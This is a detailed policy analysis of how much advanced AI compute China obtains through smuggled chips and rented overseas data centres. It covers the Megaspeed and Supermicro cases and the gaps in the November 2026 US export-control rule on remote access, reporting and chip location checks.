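The averaged estimate still depends on the detection rate. Averaging the resale median equally with the right-hand column of the table above gives 1.12 million H100e at 10 per cent detection, 656,000 at 25 per cent and 446,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI gives diversion more weight, which would widen the gaps between these figures.

ChinaTalk estimates that legal imports and Chinese-made chips together supply compute equivalent to 1.36 million H100s. Smuggled chips would make up 18 per cent of the compute inside China at the low end of the published range for smuggling, and 54 per cent at the high end.

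### Estimates that build on one another

CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI compares the estimates by year:

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | taken from CNAS | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
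| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

All of these medians fall comfortably within the other estimates' ranges. It would be easy to conclude that separate researchers had confirmed one another's results, but they were not working separately:

- ChinaTalk did not estimate 2024 at all. It adopted the CNAS figure and used a similar simulation for 2025.
- Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of dealers, its general range for sales per dealer and the method of multiplying them from earlier CNAS work.
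- All of them drew on the same few newspaper investigations. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also both used the Supermicro indictment.

If CNAS had assumed twice as many dealers as there really were, its error would have passed into the other estimates, and they would still agree. The agreement does show that several informed people find these assumptions plausible.

The evidence behind the CNAS figure is suggestive but thin. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards about 400, which implied around 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. One Chinese start-up founder separately guessed that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, though he may have been repeating what others in the trade believed.

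ChinaTalk's total also counts all 140,000 chips as H100s or better, but about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were older A100s. Using CNAS's mix would lower the 2024 figure to 103,000 H100e and ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to 415,000. The mix matters even more for 2025. Epoch AI's chip count is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's that year, but its H100e figure is 54 per cent higher because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the chips were Blackwells.

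News of a single case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025 until prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026. ChinaTalk then raised its lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose by 30 per cent to 312,000. The increase reflected new information about smuggling that had allegedly already happened.

### The 50,000-GPU gap at Megaspeed

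Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI chips and began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. Epoch AI quotes a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed-owned machines equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37 per cent of the imports, unaccounted for.

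Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law, as Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, report. The gap could have several innocent causes:

- Chips can take months to install. If Nvidia made its inventory before the last imports arrived, or while some chips were still in storage, its count would be lower.
- Nvidia catalogued machines that Megaspeed owned. The count would leave out any that Megaspeed had imported for another company or had since sold lawfully outside China.
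- The two counts may define a GPU differently. Nvidia has sometimes counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs. If 50,000 of the 86,000 GPUs in the inventory were Blackwells, and the import records counted each of those twice, the imports would come to exactly 136,000.

The last explanation is hypothetical, but it shows how large a gap definitions alone can create. The unlocated chips seem to be mostly Blackwells, which would fit a double count. It would fit smuggling equally well, since Chinese buyers wanted Blackwells more than any other chip.

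Epoch AI allows that none of the 50,000 may have gone to China, and its total is sensitive to whether any did. At 25 per cent detection, Megaspeed adds 178,000 H100e to the simple calculation above (55,500 of alleged smuggling, less 20 per cent, multiplied by four). Clearing Megaspeed would remove that entire amount, even though the company's own gap is only about 111,000.

The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the timeline that the US Commerce and Justice Departments published on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced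 no charges and did not identify the chips involved.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays another Bloomberg finding, that Megaspeed apparently imported $787 million of chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off. At about $33,800 per GPU, the average price implied by the earlier imports, that would buy some 23,000 GPUs. Some of them may already be in the 136,000, because that count ran to November 2025. Megaspeed reportedly also bought from a server maker, Aivres, so a chip designer can stop selling to a customer without stopping the supply of its chips.

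On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. These included Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The department cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, not a finding that Megaspeed had smuggled anything. Alibaba called the listing of its unit "erroneous", according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Earlier that month, Malaysia's trade minister had said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix because he saw no law that would apply if it had bought the chips for its own use.

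Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported the strongest evidence so far that Blackwells had reached a site connected to Megaspeed's former leadership. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* recounts that Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan. The rack was at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang, who took a controlling stake in Megaspeed in 2023 and left the company in August 2025. Bloomberg entered the serial number from the loan documents into a public warranty database and identified the manufacturer as Taiwan's Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought the rack.

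A borrower has little reason to invent a serial number that its bank can check, so the number is good evidence that one restricted rack was in China. It is much weaker evidence about the 50,000 GPUs, because the rack holds only 72 and it would take nearly 700 such racks to hold that many. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* adds that Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to the site. Shanghai Shuoyao said it had been one of Megaspeed's service providers and described the relationship as ordinary commercial cooperation.

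### The Supermicro prosecution

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the Californian company Supermicro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and an outside contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that prosecutors allege the three arranged, from 2024, for a company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion of servers, knowing that the servers would go on to China. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself, and the company said the alleged conduct broke its rules.

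The $2.5 billion is the value of what the Southeast Asian company bought. Epoch AI points out that prosecutors explicitly traced only $510 million of servers to China, all from April and May 2025, although they also alleged that "most" of the servers went there. Each reading gives a different number of chips:

| Reading of the charges | Value | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Only the servers that prosecutors traced | $510 million | 29,000 |
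| Half of all the servers | $1.25 billion | 71,000 |
| All the servers | $2.5 billion | 141,000 |

The conversion assumes the same mix of chips in every shipment. If 25 per cent of smuggling is detected, moving from the first row to the last would add about 360,000 H100e to the simple estimate of all smuggling. A trial could therefore change the national estimate considerably, but only if the prosecution has to prove how many servers arrived. It may only need to prove that the defendants conspired to send them.

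Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. That article gave 2 November as the date of Liaw's trial, but the judge has reportedly moved it to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's guilt or the $2.5 billion total.

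Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the country's Home Affairs Ministry complained that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent, while the company said it had been responsive.

Prosecutors say Sun helped set up decoy servers in December 2025 and lied to the Commerce Department officials who came to check them, according to *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. If so, an official who counted the machines and compared their labels with the sales records could have found nothing wrong. An inventory like the one at Megaspeed is better evidence than a sales record, but how much better depends on whether inspectors confirm that the chips inside the machines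 are the ones on the list.

### Compute that Chinese firms rent abroad

Rented chips, unlike smuggled ones, stay where the seller sent them. Renting was also generally legal until the November 2026 rule on remote access, so few companies had a reason to hide it and none had to report it. ChinaTalk still considers its estimate of rented compute, about 1.03 million H100e with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, the least certain part of its work.

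The estimate comes from another simulation, with four main ingredients:

1. Large clusters that serve Chinese companies in Southeast Asia. The one that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor has the biggest effect on the total, and there are separate ranges for projects by Tencent and Alibaba.
2. A few smaller projects with a confirmed number of GPUs, such as one for the Chinese company INF Tech.
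3. Capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, which ChinaTalk estimated from tender documents and press reports.
4. A multiplier for arrangements that nobody has discovered.

Like the detection rate in the smuggling estimates, the multiplier is used to estimate a total from the known cases, and the evidence for it is just as weak. If researchers could name projects totaling 600,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 would give 720,000 and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.2 million. According to ChinaTalk, outsiders know least about the smaller cloud companies, or neoclouds. ChinaTalk had heard many accounts of Chinese customers asking these companies for capacity but couldn't find out how many of the companies agreed.

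Even at a well-documented site, estimates of one client's compute can vary widely. The DayOne campus at Nusajaya in Johor has an estimated 584,000 H100e. ByteDance, its largest client, would have 292,000 H100e there if it used half of the campus and 526,000 if it used 90 per cent. The difference is more than a fifth of ChinaTalk's total estimate for remote access.

A Japanese example shows why ordinary records don't identify the user. Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that used to sell marketing services, bought 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a data centre near Osaka in 2025. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* relays a Financial Times report that Tencent has reserved most of the company's first 15,000 Blackwell chips for three years, through an intermediary in Tokyo. Datasection refers only to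 a "large customer" and says that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department approved its use of the chips. Here is roughly what each record would contain:

| Record | Likely entry |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters | A sale to Japan, or to Taiwan if a Taiwanese company built the servers |
| Japanese customs return | Servers arriving in Japan |
| Datasection's accounts | $272 million of equipment and a contract with an unnamed customer |
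| Osaka electricity meter | The power that the site uses |
| Intermediary's contract | Tencent's name, in a private document |

Even if all five entries were correct, the first four would not show that a Chinese company was using the chips. The 15,000 chips equal about 37,500 H100e, so it would take 27 arrangements of that size to reach ChinaTalk's estimate. The user can also change quickly. If Tencent gave up its contract and a Japanese firm took over, the compute accessible to China would fall by 37,500 H100e without any chip moving or changing owner.

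Researchers also have to avoid counting the same chips as both rented and smuggled. Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, according to NextShark. Chips that it kept in Southeast Asia for Alibaba count as remote access, while any that it sent to China count as smuggling. An analyst who treated all 136,000 imported GPUs as rented and then added 50,000 smuggled ones would count those 50,000 twice.

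Delays in sending data between China and distant data centres seem unlikely to prevent Chinese developers from using this compute for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suggests they would. Chips in a training run need fast connections to one another, but the developer can be thousands of kilometres away. A reader of the ChinaTalk article made a similar objection and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. In November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A more important limit is that the million or so H100e are spread over many sites, so no single training run could easily use them all.

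The governments of the countries that host these data centres may know little more than outside researchers. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysian customs officials need the names before they can check whether an importer later ships its chips elsewhere, but even with the list they wouldn't know who rents the chips.

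## Reporting under export controls

The companies that sell Nvidia's chips know who imports them, though Malaysia's officials may not. US export controls require sellers to keep some of that information and report part of it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has also required sellers to ask who rents the chips. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment.

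Under the rule, anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know the site gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. The restricted countries are China, Macau, Russia, Iran and about 20 others, nearly all under US arms embargoes. A company's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

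### From the factory to the final user

The duties get weaker at each step away from the chip maker:

| Company | What it must find out | What it must record or report |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory or packager | Who designed an advanced chip, and whether BIS accepts that designer | Evidence that the chip needs no licence, or a licence application to BIS |
| Chip maker, server builder or distributor | Who rents from the data centre, and who owns those customers | Licence applications and some monthly reports to BIS, the data centre's customer checks, and a notice to the buyer |
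| Importer | Whether the next recipient or use needs a licence | A licence application to BIS before passing the chips on, where the rules require one |
| Data-centre operator | Which customers have owners in restricted countries, and whom those customers serve | Answers to its suppliers, and a licence application to BIS if restricted use passes the threshold |
| Tenant that resells capacity | Usually whatever its contract with the operator demands | Answers to the operator |
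| Final user | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

Most of the factory's duties date from January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened checks on chip designers in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The customer checks further down the chain are new. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a seller must collect the data centre's screening of its customers and be able to give it to BIS. The screening must cover direct and indirect ownership, so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary.

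A requirement that companies be able to give information to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is weaker than a duty to report it. Most of the new information will stay in company files until an official asks for it, and BIS will have to know which company to ask.

According to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a seller that doesn't need a licence must still tell the buyer that one will be necessary if the chips later serve restricted customers above the threshold. The duty still applies after the chips are imported. If a data centre imports them for a Japanese customer and then rents them to a Chinese one, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule, because it removes the usual allowance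 for products with a small share of American parts.

### When a data centre refuses to answer

The licence requirement depends on whether the exporter knows of a prohibited use, and in export law "knowledge" includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. To stop exporters from avoiding the requirement by not asking questions, the rule presumes knowledge if the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

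This presumption works much better against data centres that withhold information than against those that lie. A data centre that refuses to name its tenants will find it hard to buy chips, but one that supplies a complete, false list gives the seller no obvious reason to stop the sale. The seller can check the list against company registers, but these don't record contracts between a tenant and its own customers. For example, a seller would have to identify the customers of Datasection's Japanese intermediary to learn that it rents chips on to Tencent.

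### Monthly reports from five countries

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of the end user, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Shipments to about 40 countries already required a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. The exporter has to file them, and not the recipient, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) makes clear. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents:

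- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock code and export classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the date

Reports are due on the first business day of the following month. BIS will therefore soon know how many units of each model Nvidia sells to each American cloud company in Malaysia each month, without having to divide revenue by a guessed price. It will get similar details about other buyers from licence applications.

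The reports have two weaknesses as an inventory. A stock code identifies a product type, not an individual machine, so an inspector who finds 500 H100s in a hall can't tell from the reports whether they are the 500 that the exporter declared. Each report also covers only one transaction, and no later report is due to confirm that the chips are still there or to name anyone who has started renting them.

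An exempt buyer must also still follow the worldwide rule on rented compute. Oracle, for example, can receive chips in Johor without a country licence, but it would still need BIS's approval to rent more than 12 million TPP of that compute to ByteDance.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s, 223 B300s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks are enough. The 758 H100s needed to pass 12 million TPP would use only about 1.1 megawatts of IT power. BIS guidance from May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so an exporter still relying on that figure could miss arrangements well over the new limit.

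At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is nearly three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's main training run and just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese developer can therefore do a fair amount of training without anyone applying for a licence. Replacing large clusters this way would be much harder, because reaching ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million rented H100e would take about 1,360 separate arrangements of 758 H100s each.

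Working out whether a site has crossed the threshold can be difficult. Take an imaginary data centre with 4,000 H100s and a mixed set of tenants:

| Tenant | H100s rented | Connection to a restricted country | TPP that might count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of Chinese company A | 500 | Ultimate parent | 7.9 million |
| Chinese company B | 400 | Headquarters | 6.3 million |
| Japanese reseller | 1,000 | Rents 300 of them on to company A | 4.7 million |
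| European developer | 600 | Training a model for Chinese company C | 9.5 million |
| Local banks and universities | 1,500 | None | 0 |

An operator that looks only at its own contracts, one company at a time, finds nothing above 7.9 million TPP and concludes that it doesn't need a licence. If it learns about the reseller's arrangement, company A's total becomes:

(500 + 300) × 15,832 ≈ 12.7 million TPP

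That is over the limit. Companies A and B together also exceed it, at 14.2 million, even without the reseller. Counting every connection in the table gives 28.5 million.

The European developer's chips may count because the rule covers customers that train models for restricted companies or supply models to them. But the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must add up the chips used by separate restricted customers, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Two honest operators with identical customers could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

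Splitting the chips between sites doesn't necessarily lower the total, because the rule combines "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one facility. A digital link is enough. If company B rented another 400 H100s from the same operator at a linked site in Osaka, its own total would rise from 6.3 million to 12.7 million TPP. If the Osaka site weren't linked, the two sets of 400 would count separately. Whether two sites are linked depends on how the operator has set up its network, which neither the seller nor a customs officer can see.

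The limit also applies to the capacity a customer can access, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day has access to 15.8 million TPP, but it could do far more computation by renting 700 for a year, which would give it access to only 11.1 million TPP.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

Compute doesn't need a licence if a data centre provides it exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos to show each user. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same security threat. Systems that generate text, images, video or software don't qualify. The supplier still has to file a report that gives the customer's name, the TPP provided and the checks the supplier has made, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

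ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommendation systems and also develops language models. The 36,000 B200s that it planned to use through Aolani Cloud in Malaysia come to about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the threshold of 12 million. If a supplier declared a cluster of that size exempt and the customer then switched 334 chips, less than 1 per cent of them, to training a language model, the non-exempt use would exceed the threshold. The building, the chips and the contract would stay the same, and electricity use might hardly change. Checking the declaration would require evidence about the software the chips run, which the reports described by Katten don't appear to include.

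### Rentals that began before the rule

Data centres that already supplied a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence, a period that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates will end on 17 February 2027. Applying by then isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, though the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the 12 million TPP figure to apply. Public comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days to clarify the term before the deadline.

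The rule is also unclear about recommendation systems. Katten found that its regulatory text exempts them, but its preamble gives their operators 90 days and then requires a licence.

These applications could be the best evidence so far on how much compute Chinese firms rent. ChinaTalk had to use a multiplier to account for undiscovered rental arrangements, but BIS may now receive a list of the larger ones, with customers and quantities. However, an operator that doesn't disclose its arrangements faces only the threat of "future export restrictions" under that provision, and it may take the risk if it already has all the chips it wants.

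BIS has given operators another reason to hesitate by claiming that some of these rentals were always illegal. A 2023 control required a licence for chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says that the control always covered data centres where such a company was the purchaser or remotely used more than half of the computing capacity. A Chinese tenant remotely using 400 of the 600 H100s at a small site would pass that threshold, at 67 per cent, although the whole site has only 9.5 million TPP.

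Companies had good grounds for thinking otherwise. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules because the provider wasn't shipping anything to the user. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, calls BIS's new account of the old law contestable. A third, Steptoe, raises doubts in *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) about "bare-metal" rentals, in which a customer takes whole machines for its own use.

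BIS encourages companies that broke the 2023 control under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. These disclosures would help BIS measure past rentals, but a company that makes one may be admitting a violation, and Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first. Companies would have a stronger incentive to report if BIS had offered an amnesty for rentals that its earlier advice seemed to allow.

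### Earlier attempts to collect the information

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed two reporting systems that would have covered different parts of the industry. One required American companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on large clusters. Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024) gives the cluster threshold as a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity, and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The law firm's account doesn't give a numerical precision for the threshold. At 16 bits the calculation is:

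10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

At 8 bits it is about 50,500. Either number would have limited the reports to a few very large clusters. BIS could also have sent follow-up questions about planned activities, safety test results and who held a model's parameters, and recipients would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal rested on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

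The other proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. Commerce had not completed it when the administration changed. The proposal would have addressed a gap in the November 2026 rule, which National Law Review concludes doesn't cover compute that a Chinese company rents from a site inside the United States. The gap exists because chips in an American data centre have never been exported.

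The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far more ambitious. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. Close allies had almost unrestricted access to chips, arms-embargoed countries had none, and dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national quotas. Each quota was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. With special approval, a company from one of these countries could receive at least 299,000 H100s, more than six times its country's quota.

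Small orders had a separate allowance of 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies with the broadest approval had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. To prove compliance, a company like Microsoft would have had to count its chips by country, and the big cloud companies don't publish such counts. To apply the quotas, BIS would also have needed a running total of imports for every country with a cap.

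None of this happened, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it. In the meantime BIS relied on older controls and on guidance. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a warning that supplying cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms could be a sign of prohibited military use. According to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), the change of policy confused exporters, and a year later BIS had to confirm that its licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

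The conditions for selling H200s to China, in force since January 2026, also depend on customer checks. The Federal Register text requires the Chinese recipient to screen its remote users and keep out anyone without authorisation. A Chinese cloud company must therefore enforce American restrictions on its own customers, and BIS can't easily inspect its records. The volume cap and laboratory tests on these sales are easier to check because the evidence is in the United States.

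### Malaysia as a test

In July 2025, after US pressure over smuggling, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship American-made AI chips. Officials learn from the permits which chips owners declare they are moving, but not which chips entered the country, so they can't easily notice when some are missing. For this reason, the trade minister asked the United States in December 2026 for a list of importers.

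His request came on 1 December, the day the first monthly reports under the new rule were due. Those reports should name American companies that received chips in Malaysia between 19 and 30 November. BIS will learn little from them about the chips already there, including the 584,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for DayOne's campus at Nusajaya. A list for Malaysia would therefore have to combine the new reports with older sales records from Nvidia and from the server makers that resold its chips.

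Malaysia's planned disclosure law would fill part of this gap by making data centres declare the chips they import and the electricity they use. However, electricity use is weak evidence of which chips a data centre has, and different companies may hold the chip and electricity information.

Many data centres use colocation, where the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own machines. The operator has the site's electricity meter, which tenants may not control, but it may not know which chips are in their locked racks. If the law put the whole reporting duty on the operator, the operator would have to repeat whatever its tenants told it about their chips. If the duty fell on whoever imported the chips, a tenant that leased its machines from a third company could truthfully declare that it had imported none.

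A full account of a site like Nusajaya, where ByteDance and Oracle are both clients, might need to identify who runs the building, who owns the machines, who imported them, who rents them and whom the renter serves. Malaysia's planned law would cover imports and power. The American rule covers ownership and customers, but that information goes to suppliers and BIS. Neither government will have all the information unless they share what they collect.

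Colocation operators could still supply separate power readings for each tenant, since they usually bill tenants for the power they use. They also control who enters the building and what passes through the loading dock, so they could log equipment deliveries and removals. Such a log would not cover remote users, but it would make it harder to send a few hundred servers to China unnoticed.

BIS has given Malaysia a reason to act. When it reviews licences for the five countries, it will consider the quality of each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or a lower status under US export law. A disclosure law could therefore bring Malaysian companies faster licences even if it caught no smugglers.

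### Checking that the chips are there

BIS compares paperwork with the actual machines mainly through end-use checks, which are visits to a buyer before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. In the early 2020s it completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of these checks a year worldwide, covering everything it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Visiting each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centres twice a year would take 110 checks, or about 7 to 11 per cent of that total.

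The burden is heavier for officers stationed abroad. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had only one export-control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. That region contains four of the five countries in the new rule. BIS can borrow staff from embassies or send teams from Washington, but it now also has to review licences for those countries, process applications from data centres and read the monthly reports.

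In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule. If BIS had doubts about the rule, it might put less effort into enforcing it.

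Host governments can delay or prevent checks. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS can put a foreign company on its Unverified List if the government blocks a check for 60 days, and start moving it to the Entity List after another 60. This gives the company a reason to lobby its government to allow the check, but also leaves up to four months in which somebody can move the chips. In China, BIS can carry out checks only with the Commerce Ministry's cooperation, which limits their value for the H200 sales.

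A visit works best when the officer brings a list of serial numbers and checks it against those read from the chips themselves. The decoy servers in the Supermicro case show why labels on the casing aren't enough. Even a perfect inventory would only show whether chips had been diverted. If 800 H100s were all present and correctly numbered, the officer would still need the operator's customer records to find out whether a Chinese company was using them.

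### Location checks by the chips themselves

A chip could report on its own location far more often than an officer could visit. In the simplest method, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the longest possible distance is:

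distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of that server. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The method can't distinguish Johor from Singapore itself, but that doesn't matter if the main concern is China.

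A slow reply is harder to interpret. A chip reported to be in Johor might take 30 milliseconds to reply because the network is congested or because somebody has moved the chip. Chips that never respond may be in China, in storage or broken. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could send valid replies from a computer in Johor while using the chip elsewhere. Location checks would therefore help officials most by quickly clearing the great majority of chips, leaving fewer to inspect. They wouldn't reveal remote users, who can use a chip without moving it.

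Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location. An honest cloud company might install it to reassure its supplier, but a smuggler wouldn't, so such checks are useful mainly if sellers make them a condition of sale.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location verification for exports of advanced chips. Exporters would also have to tell BIS when they learned that a chip had gone somewhere unauthorised or been tampered with. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), calling the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It also warned that rushed security features could damage trust in American chips.

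The objection is stronger against a complicated new circuit than against measuring the delay of a signed reply, which existing hardware may support. Foreign buyers may still worry that a chip that can report its location could also be shut down remotely. Publishing the software for inspection and leaving out any shutdown function would partly address that concern. Any version of the bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

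### Who can see the records

Few people outside BIS will be able to use the new information. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licence applications and related records from public disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees can obtain these records, but researchers who estimate China's compute normally can't, so published estimates might not improve even if the official count becomes much better.

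Companies have a reasonable case for secrecy. A monthly report shows who is buying which chips, how many and where, and a competitor could use it to work out when a new data centre would open. Exporters might also answer BIS's questions less fully if they expected the press to publish their answers.

BIS could reduce the problem by publishing the total TPP shipped to each of the five countries every quarter, which would let researchers test estimates like Epoch AI's. In a country with only one or two large buyers, however, a national total would reveal their purchases, so BIS might have to combine countries or delay publication. For Malaysia, the simplest solution would be for BIS to exchange importers' names confidentially with the country's customs service. The 2018 law appears to permit that if the Secretary approves.

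### Disputes over burden and authority

Data-centre operators object that the rule requires them to know things their customers have no duty to tell them. An operator can ask a tenant about its owners, but the tenant may have hundreds of customers of its own and may have promised them confidentiality. Katten recommends having customers state what they will use the compute for, and writing contracts that ban use by restricted countries and resale to them, and that let the operator audit a tenant and suspend or end its access. These measures are practical for a tenant renting 1,000 chips under a three-year contract but would be disproportionate for thousands of customers renting eight chips by the hour. Few of those smaller customers, however, could approach 12 million TPP without the operator noticing.

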